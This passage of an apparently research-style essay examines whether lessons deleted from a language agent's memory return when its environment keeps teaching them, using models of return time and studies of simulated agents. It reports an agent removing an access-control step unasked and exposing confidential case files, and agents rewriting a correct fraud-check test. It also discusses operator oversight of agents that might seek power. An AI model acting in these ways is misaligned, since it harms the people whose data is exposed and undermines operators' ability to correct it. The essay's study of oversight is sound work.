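# Whether lessons deleted from a language agent's memory return when its environment still teaches them

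## How language agents learn lessons and how those lessons are deleted

A language agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues over many steps. Coding assistants and customer-service bots can work this way. Many language agents keep text between sessions, called persistent memory, in a notes file or searchable store, for example, while the model's weights stay fixed. Some of that text records lessons, which are general statements that the agent drew from its own experience and that guide its later actions. Because the lessons are ordinary sentences, the person or company running the agent (the operator) can read them and delete the ones that seem wrong or harmful. The agent may write a deleted lesson again if it keeps receiving the same scores, tool outputs and user reactions that led to it.

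Research on agent memory has mostly looked at how agents accumulate and use what they store. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 touch on retrieval and 66 touch on forgetting. The collection is not meant to be exhaustive, so the ratio is a rough guide to the field.

### From feedback to a lesson

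Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, give a compact description of the learning loop. After each task the agent has a trajectory, which is the sequence of its observations and actions, and some feedback on how the task went. From this pair it can store "raw" experience, a detailed trace of what happened, or "condensed" experience, a summary or rule of thumb. The raw kind corresponds to a record, a stored account of a particular event, and the condensed kind to a lesson. When a new task x arrives, the agent retrieves the records R(x) and the lessons L(x) that look relevant and places them in front of the model along with the task. In simplified notation, the output is

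y = π(x, R(x), L(x))

where π is the model with its weights fixed. Whatever the agent carries over from earlier sessions enters through R and L. Deleting a lesson changes L and leaves π, R and the world as they were.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. Customers can rate each conversation from one to five stars, and the shop's software passes the rating to the agent. When one customer complains about a late parcel, the agent explains the delay and apologises, and the customer leaves two stars. When another customer makes the same complaint, the agent offers a refund in its first reply and gets five. At the end of the day, the software prompts the model to review the conversations and write down anything useful. The model writes, "Offer a refund first; ratings go up." The next morning's session starts with an empty context, but the software loads the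 notes file, so the agent opens with a refund. Some weeks later, the operator wonders why refunds have doubled, finds the note and deletes it.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of learning between three roles, all played by the same model in the experiments. One role attempts the task, another extracts lessons from the attempt's successes and errors, and the third turns those lessons into entries in a growing playbook. Each entry is a bullet with an identifier and counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. The system can learn from execution feedback alone, without anyone supplying correct answers. The shop agent is in a similar position, since nobody told it that refunds were a good idea.

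Systems also differ in how much evidence they need before they write a lesson. The lesson writer in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reads the trace of a single episode, marked as a success or a failure, and outputs memory entries or nothing, so one conversation can be enough. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), the model is instructed to compare several attempts before it edits the memory and, where they disagree, to keep only what the evidence clearly supports. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the model scores each candidate lesson when a task ends, and the surrounding software writes only those above a confidence threshold. An agent's write threshold is the number of supporting observations it needs before it stores a lesson. The evidence supply is how often the environment produces observations that support a given lesson. In the shop,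 this is how often refund conversations end in high ratings.

Once a note exists, it also affects the evidence the agent collects. *Hippo* (2026) describes a loop in which memory guides decisions on later tasks, and the experience from those tasks feeds the next revision of the memory. An agent that follows the refund note offers everybody a refund, gets five-star ratings, and stops seeing how customers react to anything else. When the operator deletes the note, the agent presumably goes back to the mixture of opening replies that first let it notice the difference.

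### Why operators delete lessons

Pruning means deleting chosen lessons or records, by hand or by an automatic rule, while a wipe deletes the whole memory so that the agent starts as if new. Agents may rarely do either on their own. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), agents explored a simulated island for thirty hours with a log of events and a file of knowledge, and they rarely deleted anything they had written.

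One reason to delete records from an agent's memory is that some contain errors. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too. This tendency, which they call experience-following, spreads mistakes because an agent that copies a flawed record then stores the result as a new record. In their test on questions about electronic health records, an agent that stored every execution got 13.04% right, compared with 16.89% for an agent with a fixed memory of 100 records and 38.86% for one that stored only the executions matching the known answer. Lessons can also harm performance. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), playbooks that agents wrote for themselves sometimes helped and sometimes lowered performance by as much as 69.6 points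 compared with having no playbook.

Lessons and facts also go out of date, and Ding and colleagues note that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence simply because it is retrieved more strongly. Users ask for private information to be removed. Some lessons lead to unsafe habits, even when the request behind them was harmless. In one case from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a note left over from deleting a scratch file led an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to remove an access-control step without asking, which opened confidential safeguarding case files to every reader on the account. With the note in memory, the agent acted unsafely ten times out of ten.

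Xiong and colleagues tested an automatic rule that deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it enough times to judge it and scored poorly, on average, on the tasks where it was used. With a strict evaluator that compared outputs with the true answers, the rule raised accuracy on a network-intrusion task from 63.33% to 67.67%. With another language model as a coarser evaluator, it lowered accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* estimates the value of each block of lessons by randomly including or omitting blocks on practice tasks and comparing success. Average success was 66.9 with this method, 55.5 with the whole playbook and 53.8 when the agent chose which lessons to keep.

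Neither method would help the shop. If success is measured by customer ratings, the refund note passes every test, so the operator has to overrule the score by hand. The note differs from a plain mistake because customers keep rewarding the behavior after the operator deletes the note. When an operator deletes a false belief about how a tool works, the tool's next outputs will tend to confirm that the deletion was right.

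When people can read an agent's memory, deleting lessons from it seems like a strong way to control the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that an agent which stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences is easier to inspect, and that people can more easily detect and disable one that plans to seek power. They also argue that because the weights of the model inside the agent do not change while the agent runs, a model with a long-term plan of its own would have to leave information about the plan in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret. Users of Claude Code, a coding assistant, can already open any of its memory files in a text editor with one command, according to Anthropic's *Manage Claude's memory*.

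An operator who can read a lesson can unteach it by deleting the line only if the agent's behaviour depends on that line and nothing writes it again. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim that operators can unteach lessons this way. The first condition is doubtful for the notes that Claude Code writes for itself from a user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic describes them as context that the model reads, not as configuration that the software enforces. Whether something writes the line again depends on what supported the lesson.

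### Where the basis of a lesson sits

The refund lesson has three sources that an operator can act on: the sentence in the notes file, the stored conversations and ratings the agent drew it from, and the environment, which here is the customers who like refunds.

If the operator deletes only the sentence, the next session opens without the advice, and that may be enough to change the first reply. But the old conversations are still in storage. If the evening review covers the past month, the model can draw the same conclusion from them before another customer writes in. The transcripts can also affect replies without any note, since an agent that retrieves a five-star refund conversation as an example will tend to follow it. Some designs link each lesson to its source evidence. WikiTrace, the system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), does this so that the agent can check whether the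 lesson fits the task at hand. An operator could follow the same links to find the records that should be deleted with the lesson.

The number of records that must be deleted depends on how they support the conclusion. In *MemCut* (2026), a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. The assistant can infer this from four facts (the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and the identity of the people), each supported by two stored messages. Deleting both messages behind any one fact is enough to prevent the inference. An automatic cleanup that searched only the 20 most similar messages found two of these eight, but they supported different facts, so the assistant could still make the inference.

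Each well-rated refund independently supports the refund lesson, so deleting a few changes little. The testing method in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) is suitably strict for such cases because it counts a fact as unsupported only after all the records that support it are gone. The requirement for a lesson is slightly weaker, since the surviving conversations only need to fall below the write threshold.

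Suppose the operator deletes the note and all the old conversations, or wipes the whole memory. The agent will still give some refunds, because the shop's policy allows them, and customers will still respond with good ratings. To remove this last support for the lesson, the shop has to change what the agent experiences, for instance by subtracting the cost of each refund from the score or by no longer passing on the ratings. But if the shop does only that, the old note stays in the file, and the agent may keep offering refunds because of it, even though its experience no longer supports the lesson.

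### What counts as a return

Re-derivation occurs when an agent writes a deleted lesson again, or acts on it again, because new experience supports it. A lesson can also come back without new experience, from residue, which means copies, summaries or other traces that survived the deletion. Memory software produces many of these. In one run in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), the model wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 turns of conversation, and deleting an original message leaves such derived text in place. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore counts the deletion of a message as correct only if everything the model derived from it is deleted too. If a weekly summary had included the refund note, the agent could read it there the next morning and write it back without learning anything new from a customer. The old transcripts also count as residue, because a lesson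 rewritten from them does not come from new experience, even though they are not copies of the note.

The model's training can also produce the same behaviour. A language model is trained on a lot of text about customer service, so it may offer a refund in its first conversation. In that case the habit never depended on the note, and its presence after the deletion is not evidence of relearning. Zhao and colleagues found something similar on knowledge-heavy question sets, where agents often succeeded using knowledge the model already had and retrieved experience added little. An experimenter can measure the baseline by running a second agent with the same model, an empty memory and no ratings yet, and counting how often it opens by offering a refund.

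An operator can test whether a deleted lesson returns by checking whether a sentence with the same meaning reappears in memory and whether the behaviour comes back. The return time is the number of episodes or hours before either happens, and it can differ between the note and the behaviour. In the shop, the operator would search the notes file every evening for the advice in any wording ("lead with compensation" counts) and record the share of complaints that the agent answers with an immediate refund. Suppose that share was 70% with the note, and 20% both for a new agent and on the day after the deletion. If it climbs back to 70% over the next 300 conversations, the behaviour has returned, with a return time of 300 conversations. If the note or the behaviour has not returned by the time the operator stops looking, its return time is known only to be longer than the period observed. Nobody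 appears to have published this measurement for an agent followed over weeks in an unchanged environment, so the available answers come from theory and from experiments that cover part of the sequence.

A deleted note can return without the behaviour it once produced. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that gives its agent lessons but no records, and found that removing the lessons made the agent worse at web tasks. Replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols did little harm, so the presence of some text seemed to matter more than its content. They mainly measured success on whole tasks, however, which could hide a change in one particular habit. In *The Memory Trap*, notes did control particular actions. All six notes from Claude Sonnet 5 led the agent to rewrite a correct test of a fraud check, while without memory it kept the test's expected values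 in all 12 sessions. The operator therefore has to measure whether a returning refund note would also bring back the refunds.

The behaviour can also return without the note. Retrieved transcripts may be enough to bring it back, or the agent may notice the ratings during one long session and adjust before writing anything down. An operator who checks only the notes file would not see that the agent was issuing the refunds again.

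## When a deleted lesson should return, in theory

If the shop's operator deletes the refund note and the customers stay the same, the time until the note returns depends on how often the ratings support it and on how much support the agent needs. The shop, the model below and its numbers are all invented for illustration.

### A model of the return time

In each episode, here one conversation about a complaint, there is a probability p that something happens that supports the lesson. For the refund note this is a refund followed by five stars. The agent notices and records such an event with probability q, and it writes the lesson when it has recorded m of them, so m is the write threshold. Supporting observations then enter memory at a rate of r = pq per episode, and the mean return time is

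m / (pq)

episodes. Suppose that after the deletion the agent still answers 20% of complaints with an immediate refund and that half of those customers leave five stars, which makes p = 0.1. If the evening review picks up half of these cases, q = 0.5. The note then returns after 20 episodes on average if one observation is enough, and after 40 if the agent needs two.

Individual cases vary widely around the mean. With m = 1, the note has about an even chance of returning within 14 episodes, but in 5% of cases it is still absent after 60. Its absence after 20 episodes is therefore weak evidence that it won't return, because a note that will eventually return is still absent at that point 36% of the time with m = 1 and 74% of the time with m = 2.

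The count m includes only the observations that the agent still lacks. If the operator deletes the note but leaves one old five-star refund conversation in storage, m falls from 2 to 1 and the mean return time falls from 40 episodes to 20. If two remain, the agent can rewrite the note from this residue at the next review.

The value of q may be low for lessons about failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small language models are to write a particular tool call before and after they see it fail. Seeing the failed call and its error message made all six models more likely to write the same call. When the models always chose their most probable output, they wrote exactly that call on 19% of items after seeing it fail, up from 0% before. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, whatever message followed it. The test covers an agent's next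 move within a session, not the notes it writes afterwards, but it is a reason to doubt that every recorded failure teaches the agent to avoid something.

An operator may respond to a returning note by deleting it on a schedule, every T episodes. With m = 1, the probability that the note is still absent t episodes after a deletion is roughly e^(−rt). Averaging this over the T episodes between deletions gives the share of time without the note, so the note is present for a share of

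1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With r = 0.05, the note is in the file 37% of the time if the operator deletes it every 20 episodes, and 80% of the time if the operator deletes it every 100. To keep that share below 10%, the operator would have to delete the note every four episodes. Raising the write threshold to m = 2 reduces the share from 37% to about 10% with a deletion every 20 episodes, provided that each deletion also clears any single observation the agent has collected since the previous deletion.

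Counting to m treats all observations as equally informative. An agent that followed Bayes' rule would instead divide the probability of each observation if the lesson is true by its probability if the lesson is false, and multiply the odds of the lesson by the result. Suppose the agent starts at odds of 1:9, a 10% belief that refunds raise ratings, and writes the lesson when the odds reach 9:1. The odds have to grow by a factor of 81, which takes four observations that each triple them. At 0.05 observations per episode, that takes 80 episodes on average. If the model's training already makes the lesson as likely as not, two such observations are enough.

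Real evidence is mixed, and this matters more for false lessons than for true ones. Suppose 60% of refunds earn five stars if the lesson is true and 20% if it is false. A five-star rating then triples the odds that the lesson is true, and any lower rating halves them. If the lesson is true, the agent needs about a dozen rated refunds, on average, to raise those odds from 1:9 to 9:1. If it is false, the odds tend to fall, and the chance that they ever reach 9:1 is at most 1 in 81. An agent that weighed its evidence properly would therefore nearly always relearn a true lesson, given time, and would seldom relearn a false one. Language models do not carry out this calculation, so their notes may be less well founded.

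### Deletion in a simulated memory

Li, in *What should we forget?*, tested similar reasoning in a simulation of biological memory. The work concerns brains and immune systems, not language agents, but it includes a deletion followed by continued experience. Li begins with a proposition that whether further experience can replace stored knowledge depends on how the learner's lifetime compares with the mixing time of its experience, which is roughly how long the stream of events takes to show its usual range of situations. If the mixing time is much shorter than the lifetime, the learner can recover a lost regularity by continuing to observe, and storing it only saves time. If the mixing time is much longer, the regularity still exists, but the learner will not see enough of it again. If the world drifts, or if averages over time never settle, there is no stable value to recover, however long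 the learner observes.

In the simulation, a memory of limited capacity stored entries linking cues to outcomes and rewrote them from a window of recent evidence. Li deleted a third of the entries and then kept feeding the memory new episodes. A second memory, the sham, received the same episodes with nothing deleted, so any difference between the two is due to the deletion.

Deletion reduced accuracy on the affected cues from 0.947 to 0.502, which is chance level. When the deleted material recurred at short intervals, accuracy rose to 0.939 without any retraining or error signal, recovering 98% of the loss. The two memories became indistinguishable. When the material had appeared only during the warm-up, nothing returned, while the sham still scored 0.947.

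Li then varied the interval at which the deleted material recurred, over a hundredfold range. Recovery fell smoothly from complete to none as the interval grew, and half of the loss was recovered at an interval of 117 episodes. The predicted interval was 120, which is the number of episodes remaining divided by m, the number of observations a rewrite needs. The 117 episodes are the spacing of the evidence, not the time a lesson takes to return, but they fit the formula above. If evidence arrives every 1/r episodes, a lesson takes about m/r episodes to rebuild, which is less than the time remaining only if the spacing is below the time remaining divided by m.

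The result was different when Li let the cues change gradually after the deletion. The memory soon rewrote the missing entries and matched the sham at every rate of drift, but both memories got worse on the original material. At the largest drift reported, they scored 0.519 on the original cues, barely above chance, and 0.806 on the current version of the same cues. The memory had learned the current cues without recovering what it held before. Li therefore warns that relearning cannot count as recovery, and that an experiment measuring only performance in the current environment cannot distinguish the two.

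The same confusion could arise in the shop if customers came to prefer vouchers over the summer and the agent, after the deletion, wrote "Offer a voucher first." Ratings would be back to their old level, but the refund lesson would not have returned. To find out whether the deletion made any difference, the operator would need the equivalent of Li's sham, a second agent that handles the same complaints and keeps its note. If that agent also moved from refunds to vouchers, the lesson changed because of the customers' new preference, not the deletion.

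Li also argues that a memory should "forget what ongoing experience can reconstruct, and retain what it cannot." The lessons that are safest to forget are therefore also the hardest for an operator to remove for good, because everyday experience keeps teaching them. A lesson from a single rare event, such as a one-time outage, is easy to remove but may be impossible to get back.

### When the agent's choices produce the evidence

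In Li's simulation, both memories received the same episodes regardless of their contents. A language agent's memory affects what the agent does and therefore what it sees, so deleting a lesson can change p as well as the memory file.

Suppose the shop's agent has a tool for tracking parcels and a note that reads, "Do not use the tracking tool for foreign parcels; it fails." While the agent obeys the note, it never calls the tool on a foreign parcel, so it gathers no new evidence that the note is true. If the note is true and someone deletes it, the agent will try the tool again and see it fail. Suppose also that one complaint in ten concerns a foreign parcel, that the agent always tries the tool on it, and that the agent rewrites the note after noticing one failure. The note will then return after ten conversations on average.

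If the note is false because the tool failed once during an outage and has worked ever since, the agent won't find out while it follows the note. Deleting the note lets the agent try the tool, see that it works and keep using it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, analysed this trap as the hot stove effect. The name comes from a remark by Mark Twain, retold in Fujikawa's (2009) *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat which has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold. Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. Learners keep trying an option they overestimate, which corrects the estimate, but they stop trying one they underestimate, so that error remains. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling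 Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, later proved that the bias remains even if the learner tries the option less often rather than avoiding it entirely. Most Bayesian learners also end up underestimating an option's value, even though they weigh the evidence carefully.

Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learning is slow or imprecise, or when the learner recalls its experience less reliably. Deletion is an extreme form of unreliable recall, so their result covers both versions of the tracking note. Less reliable recall leads learners to retry options they had wrongly rejected, but it also makes them persist longer with poor options, as the agent does when it calls a broken tool again.

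The strength of the effect in practice is less clear. Fujikawa had 42 students in Kyoto choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students chose the better button 48% of the time, against 63% in earlier experiments with the same payoffs, and Fujikawa attributes the lower figure to a stronger hot stove effect. Three students pressed the better button exactly once in 400 rounds, although the table does not show whether that one press paid nothing. Also showing people what the other button would have paid limits the effect. An agent that saw the results of calls it did not make, for instance in another agent's logs, would be protected in the same way.

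An agent can also correct a false negative lesson without deletion if its tasks keep bringing it back to the thing it failed at. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, that searched for an apple and a potato and ran out of moves before finding either. In later episodes the agent found objects of the same kinds, and the stored explanation for the earlier failures became the number of moves a search takes. This is one case from one run, but it suggests that a false lesson lasts only if it stops the agent from gathering evidence against it.

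Deleting a false lesson does not always get rid of it either. If the tracking tool works 80% of the time and the agent writes the false note after any single failure, it will write the note again after five calls on average. It will then stop calling the tool, so nothing in its later experience will correct the mistake. An agent that compares each failure with the successes it has recorded since the deletion would have little reason to write the note.

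### Stores that replace their contents and stores that only grow

The long-run effect of a deletion also depends on whether new entries overwrite old ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, built a memory with four slots per task. Two slots hold evidence from successes and two hold evidence from failures, and in each pair one slot keeps the best evidence so far while the other follows recent changes. New experience updates or replaces what is in a slot and never adds a fifth. They analyse errors in such a memory with a simple model in which a clean slot becomes erroneous with probability at most γ per step and an erroneous slot becomes clean with probability at least λ. In the long run, the erroneous share is at most

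γ / (γ + λ)

This expression does not depend on the starting contents. If the probabilities are exactly 0.02 and 0.08, the share settles at 20%. Cleaning every slot at once brings the share to zero, but it rises to 10% after about seven steps and almost 18% after twenty. To change the long-run level, the operator has to change γ, which is how easily errors get in, or λ, which is how quickly new experience replaces them.

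The same formula applies to the refund note if γ is the rate at which the agent writes it and λ is the rate at which something displaces it. The ratings never contradict the note, so λ is close to zero and the long-run share is close to one. The operator can raise λ by pruning regularly.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an append-only store, in which the agent can add records but never remove them. It contrasts this design with the replacement model of Yang and colleagues, which has a stable long-run state because old contents can disappear. In the experiment, an agent answered a question about an invented company 150 times. Each time, it read eight records drawn at random from its store, answered, and added the answer as a new record. Most runs began with ten records, nine of them false.

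Of the first 15 runs, eight ended with at most 31% false records and seven with at least 51%, including six above 93%. The state of the store after two steps predicted how 12 of the 15 would end, and its state after 30 steps was no better a predictor. Chen and colleagues had expected to explain this early predictability by the growth of the store, since each new record counts for less as the total rises. They withdrew that explanation after calculating that this arithmetic leaves every outcome possible for the first 49 steps, so they cannot yet derive the pattern they measured.

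The timing of corrections also mattered. Chen and colleagues supplied a fixed number of true answers during the run, either at the start, evenly spaced or at the end. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 20% with early corrections, 33% with evenly spaced ones and 40% with late ones, compared with 47% without any. The operator of a strictly append-only store can't remove false records, and can only add corrections to outnumber them.

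If the operator breaks the rule and deletes some records, deleting them early changes the mixture more than deleting them late. Removing five false records from a store of ten with nine false lowers the false share from 90% to 80%, while removing five from a store of 160 with 144 false lowers it only to 89.7%. But a partial cleanup could make the store more likely to end up mostly false, since runs that began half false ended that way more often than runs that began 90% false.

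These results come from an agent that learned only from its own records, with no customers or tools to confirm or contradict it. They also depend on how the agent retrieves records. When Chen and colleagues replaced the random draw with a search for similar text, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by as much as 50 percentage points. So the agent's own earlier answers can preserve a claim without any support from the environment if the store only grows, but if the store replaces its contents, a claim lasts only as long as the agent keeps writing it again from new experience.

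### Deletions that feedback supports or opposes

In the classical theory of belief change, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, removing a belief is called contraction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), a successful contraction leaves a set of beliefs that no longer implies the removed one, unless it is a logical truth. This is a stricter standard than deleting a line from a file, because other beliefs that jointly imply the removed one cannot all stay. But the guarantee covers only the moment after the removal. A separate rule requires the agent to accept whatever new information it receives, so if the same claim arrives again, the agent believes it again. The theory does not explicitly represent time or specify what information arrives next.

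For a language agent that learns from scores, the evidence it gets after a deletion depends on how the lesson affects the score. Feedback supports a deletion if the agent scores as well or better without the lesson. This is true of a useless note such as "Always give the order number twice" and of the false note about the tracking tool. Once the operator has deleted such a note and the records behind it, the environment provides no steady evidence for it, so p is near zero and the return time is long. Feedback opposes a deletion if the agent scores worse without the lesson. The agent then keeps encountering the difference in scores that originally taught it the lesson, and the note should return after about m/(pq) episodes.

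An agent can misjudge which kind of lesson it has. Yang and colleagues point out that a score usually arrives for a whole task and goes to every memory the agent retrieved for it, including any that contributed nothing. A useless memory that often appears alongside useful ones can look valuable, which they call the memory-reward trap. More data does not solve this. If a memory's estimated value is its average score over n uses, the expected squared error, measured against the score the agent would get if someone deliberately put that memory in front of it, is

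a² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the scores and a is the bias from the circumstances in which the agent tends to retrieve it. The second term shrinks as n grows, and the first does not. In the shop, if 80% of conversations end well anyway, the advice to repeat the order number will be present in a lot of five-star conversations. An agent that only checks whether good ratings followed may write the advice again after the operator deletes it. It would have to compare conversations with and without the repeated number to see that there is no difference.

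By contrast, an agent that evaluates its evidence carefully will relearn the refund note more reliably than a careless one, because customers do give higher ratings to conversations that open with a refund. Once the note is back, the agent also gives more refunds and so sees more evidence for the note. If the share of complaints answered with a refund rises from 20% to 70% and half of those customers still leave five stars, p rises from 0.1 to 0.35.

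The hot stove effect can help the operator here, because the agent relearns the value of refunds only by giving some. After the deletion, all the evidence for the note comes from the 20% of complaints that the agent answers with a refund. If a stricter refund policy reduced that share to 2%, the mean return time with m = 1 would rise from 20 conversations to 200, even though customers liked refunds just as much.

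## Experiments that erase a lesson and return the agent to its world

Researchers have tested deletions like the shop's in simulated worlds, where they can erase a lesson from an agent's files, send the agent back and compare it with an unedited copy. In the most direct test, from their island study, Cloos and colleagues erased one piece of knowledge from each of three agents that had explored for thirty hours, then gave the agents tasks that required it.

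### Erasing techniques on a simulated island

The island has raised platforms of different heights, a tall pillar known as the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 lived there, each on its own copy of the island and with no assigned goal. An agent reads a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour the software ends the session and resets the island, keeping only the agent's folder of files. The folder holds the event log, the knowledge file, and any scripts or other notes the agent has written. At the start of the next session, the model receives the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each logged event.

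The physics of the island never changes, so an agent that loses a lesson can learn it again from the same source. One such lesson is rock-shattering, where throwing the rock hard enough creates up to eight new cubes on impact. Cloos and colleagues built this rule into the island without telling the agents, and almost all 13 discovered it.

After the thirty hours, each agent had one hour on a fresh island for each of four tasks. It had to build as many five-cube towers as possible, get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, build the tallest tower it could, and throw a cube onto the Spire quickly without climbing a platform. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so an agent that builds a third must have made more cubes. Thirteen new agents with the same model and empty memory files did the same tasks.

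Cloos and colleagues picked three of the experienced agents and erased every mention of one item from both the log and the knowledge file. They had to edit the log too because the agents are instructed not to rewrite or delete old entries there. The original and edited versions of each agent then did every task five times.

Without rock-shattering, Agent 2 built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three tasks did not change. Agent 1 lost the technique of throwing a cube while jumping, which adds the speed of the jump to the throw. The researchers had not known their simulator allowed this. Its time to land a cube on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The same deletion improved its score for getting objects onto the Spire. Cloos and colleagues suggest that the agent went back to placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

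These deletions worked at once and mainly affected tasks where the lesson mattered. On web tasks, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that corrupted lessons did about as well as real ones. One likely reason is that a language model's training covers a lot about websites and nothing about a rock that produces cubes. Cloos and colleagues chose the three agents, and the five runs repeat a test of the same memory, so the results do not show how often such a deletion would work on agents with other histories.

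The deletions may also have been incomplete. Cloos and colleagues say they edited the two memory files, but their description of the procedure does not mention the agents' scripts. Some agents wrote scripts for handling the rock, including Agent 9, which had one that fetched the rock and threw it at bowling pins at a chosen speed. If Agent 2 had kept a similar script, running it could have produced new cubes and revealed the technique. Its drop to two towers suggests that it had no such script or did not use it.

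Agent 1's result is harder to interpret. A cube thrown straight up from the ground at full speed does not reach the top of the Spire, yet the edited agent got one there in 19 minutes. If that figure is a median, like those in the study's charts, the agent succeeded in at least three of its five runs. More than half of the fresh agents failed the same task. So the edited agent may have kept something useful, such as a script or general knowledge about throwing, or it may have rediscovered the jump throw, in which case the lesson came back in under 20 minutes. The scores alone do not show which happened.

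### How long a fresh agent takes to find the technique

The fresh agents allow a rough estimate of how long rock-shattering would take to return. Two of the 13 built more than two towers within their hour, so they must have found the technique. If an agent has the same chance h of finding it in every hour, it will have found it by hour n with probability

1 − (1 − h)^n

and the mean wait is 1/h hours. With h = 2/13, or about 15%, the mean wait is 6.5 hours, and 99% of agents would know the technique by hour 30. This fits the long runs, in which almost all agents found it. In the terms of the earlier formula, h is the hourly value of pq for a lesson that needs only one observation.

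This is a rough calculation, not a result from the study. With so few agents, the two successes are compatible with anywhere from a 2% to a 45% chance of finding the technique each hour, or an average wait of between two and fifty hours. The long runs make a chance near 2% unlikely, because at that rate fewer than half of the agents would have found the technique in thirty hours. If "almost all" means 12 of 13, the long runs alone point to a chance of about 8% an hour and an average wait of 12 hours.

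The two groups also had different instructions. The fresh agents needed cubes for their towers, while the long-run agents had no goal and could spend an hour on something else. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground with the same twelve cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Needing more cubes probably makes discovery faster, which would explain why the first estimate is shorter than the second.

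Building a third tower is also an imperfect sign that an agent discovered the technique. An agent can find the technique too late to use it, or knock over its towers with the rock. Of the 13 long-run agents, nearly all had the technique in their notes, but only eight built more than two towers. If fresh agents that discovered the technique built a third tower at the same rate, about three of them discovered it, and the mean wait falls to a little over four hours.

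Cloos and colleagues print the messages of one fresh agent that found the technique by accident. The agent built two towers, concluded that this was the maximum possible with twelve cubes, and saved its notes. The study's software prompts an agent to continue whenever it stops, and this one went on exploring. It built a step, climbed a low plateau, picked up the rock and carried it down. After setting it down, the agent noticed a thirteenth cube in the list of objects. It guessed that the rock was involved, threw it hard to check, and got another cube. More throws brought the number of loose cubes to 22 and knocked over one of the towers, which the agent rebuilt. It confirmed that five towers were finished and began planning a sixth.

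This agent thought it had finished before it made the discovery. In a deployment that ends the session when the task seems complete, it would have stopped at two towers and learned nothing about the rock. Whether an agent finds the evidence therefore depends on whether it has spare time to explore, as well as on the island's physics. An agent with an erased lesson also differs from a fresh one because it keeps its other notes. Its notes on how to reach and carry the rock could speed up the rediscovery, but its notes about other projects could keep it busy elsewhere.

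The same calculation gives a much longer wait for the jump throw. Cloos and colleagues say in one passage that six agents discovered it and in another that seven recorded it. These counts imply an hourly chance of 2% to 2.5% and a mean wait of 40 to 50 hours for an agent with no particular goal. Agent 1, whose task was to get a cube onto the Spire, may have rediscovered it in 19 minutes. A deleted lesson could therefore stay lost for days while the agent has no use for it, but return within an hour once the agent has a task that needs it.

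### Erasing a false belief

The third deletion removed a mistaken claim from the notes of Agent 7, that placing cubes does not stack them reliably and that an agent should throw them into position. Agent 7 was one of the weakest tower builders among the experienced agents, although it knew how to make more cubes. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the claim, it built significantly taller towers. Two of the experienced agents had managed towers of only four cubes, lower than the worst result among the fresh agents, which had empty memories.

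The island supports this belief less than it supports rock-shattering, since an agent that tries to place cubes will usually stack them eventually. But the false belief could still return if an agent wrote a general rule after a failed attempt. The fresh agent described above failed several times before its towers stood. The software rejected one placement because the agent was standing on the spot and another because the target was slightly too low, and in a third case the cube came to rest beside the tower. The fresh agent kept adjusting the height and recorded what worked.

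Nobody erased Agent 12's false belief, so its case shows what happens when such a note stays. The agent measured a jump at about two centimetres and concluded that jumping was useless for climbing. It labelled the claim "verified", although the file contains instructions to separate what agents have tested from what they suspect, and added the advice not to waste time trying to climb. All 12 other agents recorded that jumping and then moving gets them onto the platforms. In an example of the hot stove effect, Agent 12 never got onto a platform in thirty hours or in the tests afterwards.

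Such notes do not always last. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that nobody could place the rock. In its second hour it tried again with a higher target position, and the rock stayed in place. It then used the rock as a step and reached the top of the Spire. Agent 9 may have tried again because its note only described the rock as impossible to place, while Agent 12's note also included an instruction to stop trying, but two cases are too few to establish that.

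### When the evidence stops and then resumes

On the island, the same evidence is available every hour, but in many settings the evidence for a lesson disappears for a while and then returns. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households in which a resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again. A robot has to answer questions about where objects are, and it can look in up to three rooms per question. It learns only from what it sees there. During an illness, a glass that normally stands in the kitchen is more likely to be on the bedside table, but the robot is not told that anyone is ill.

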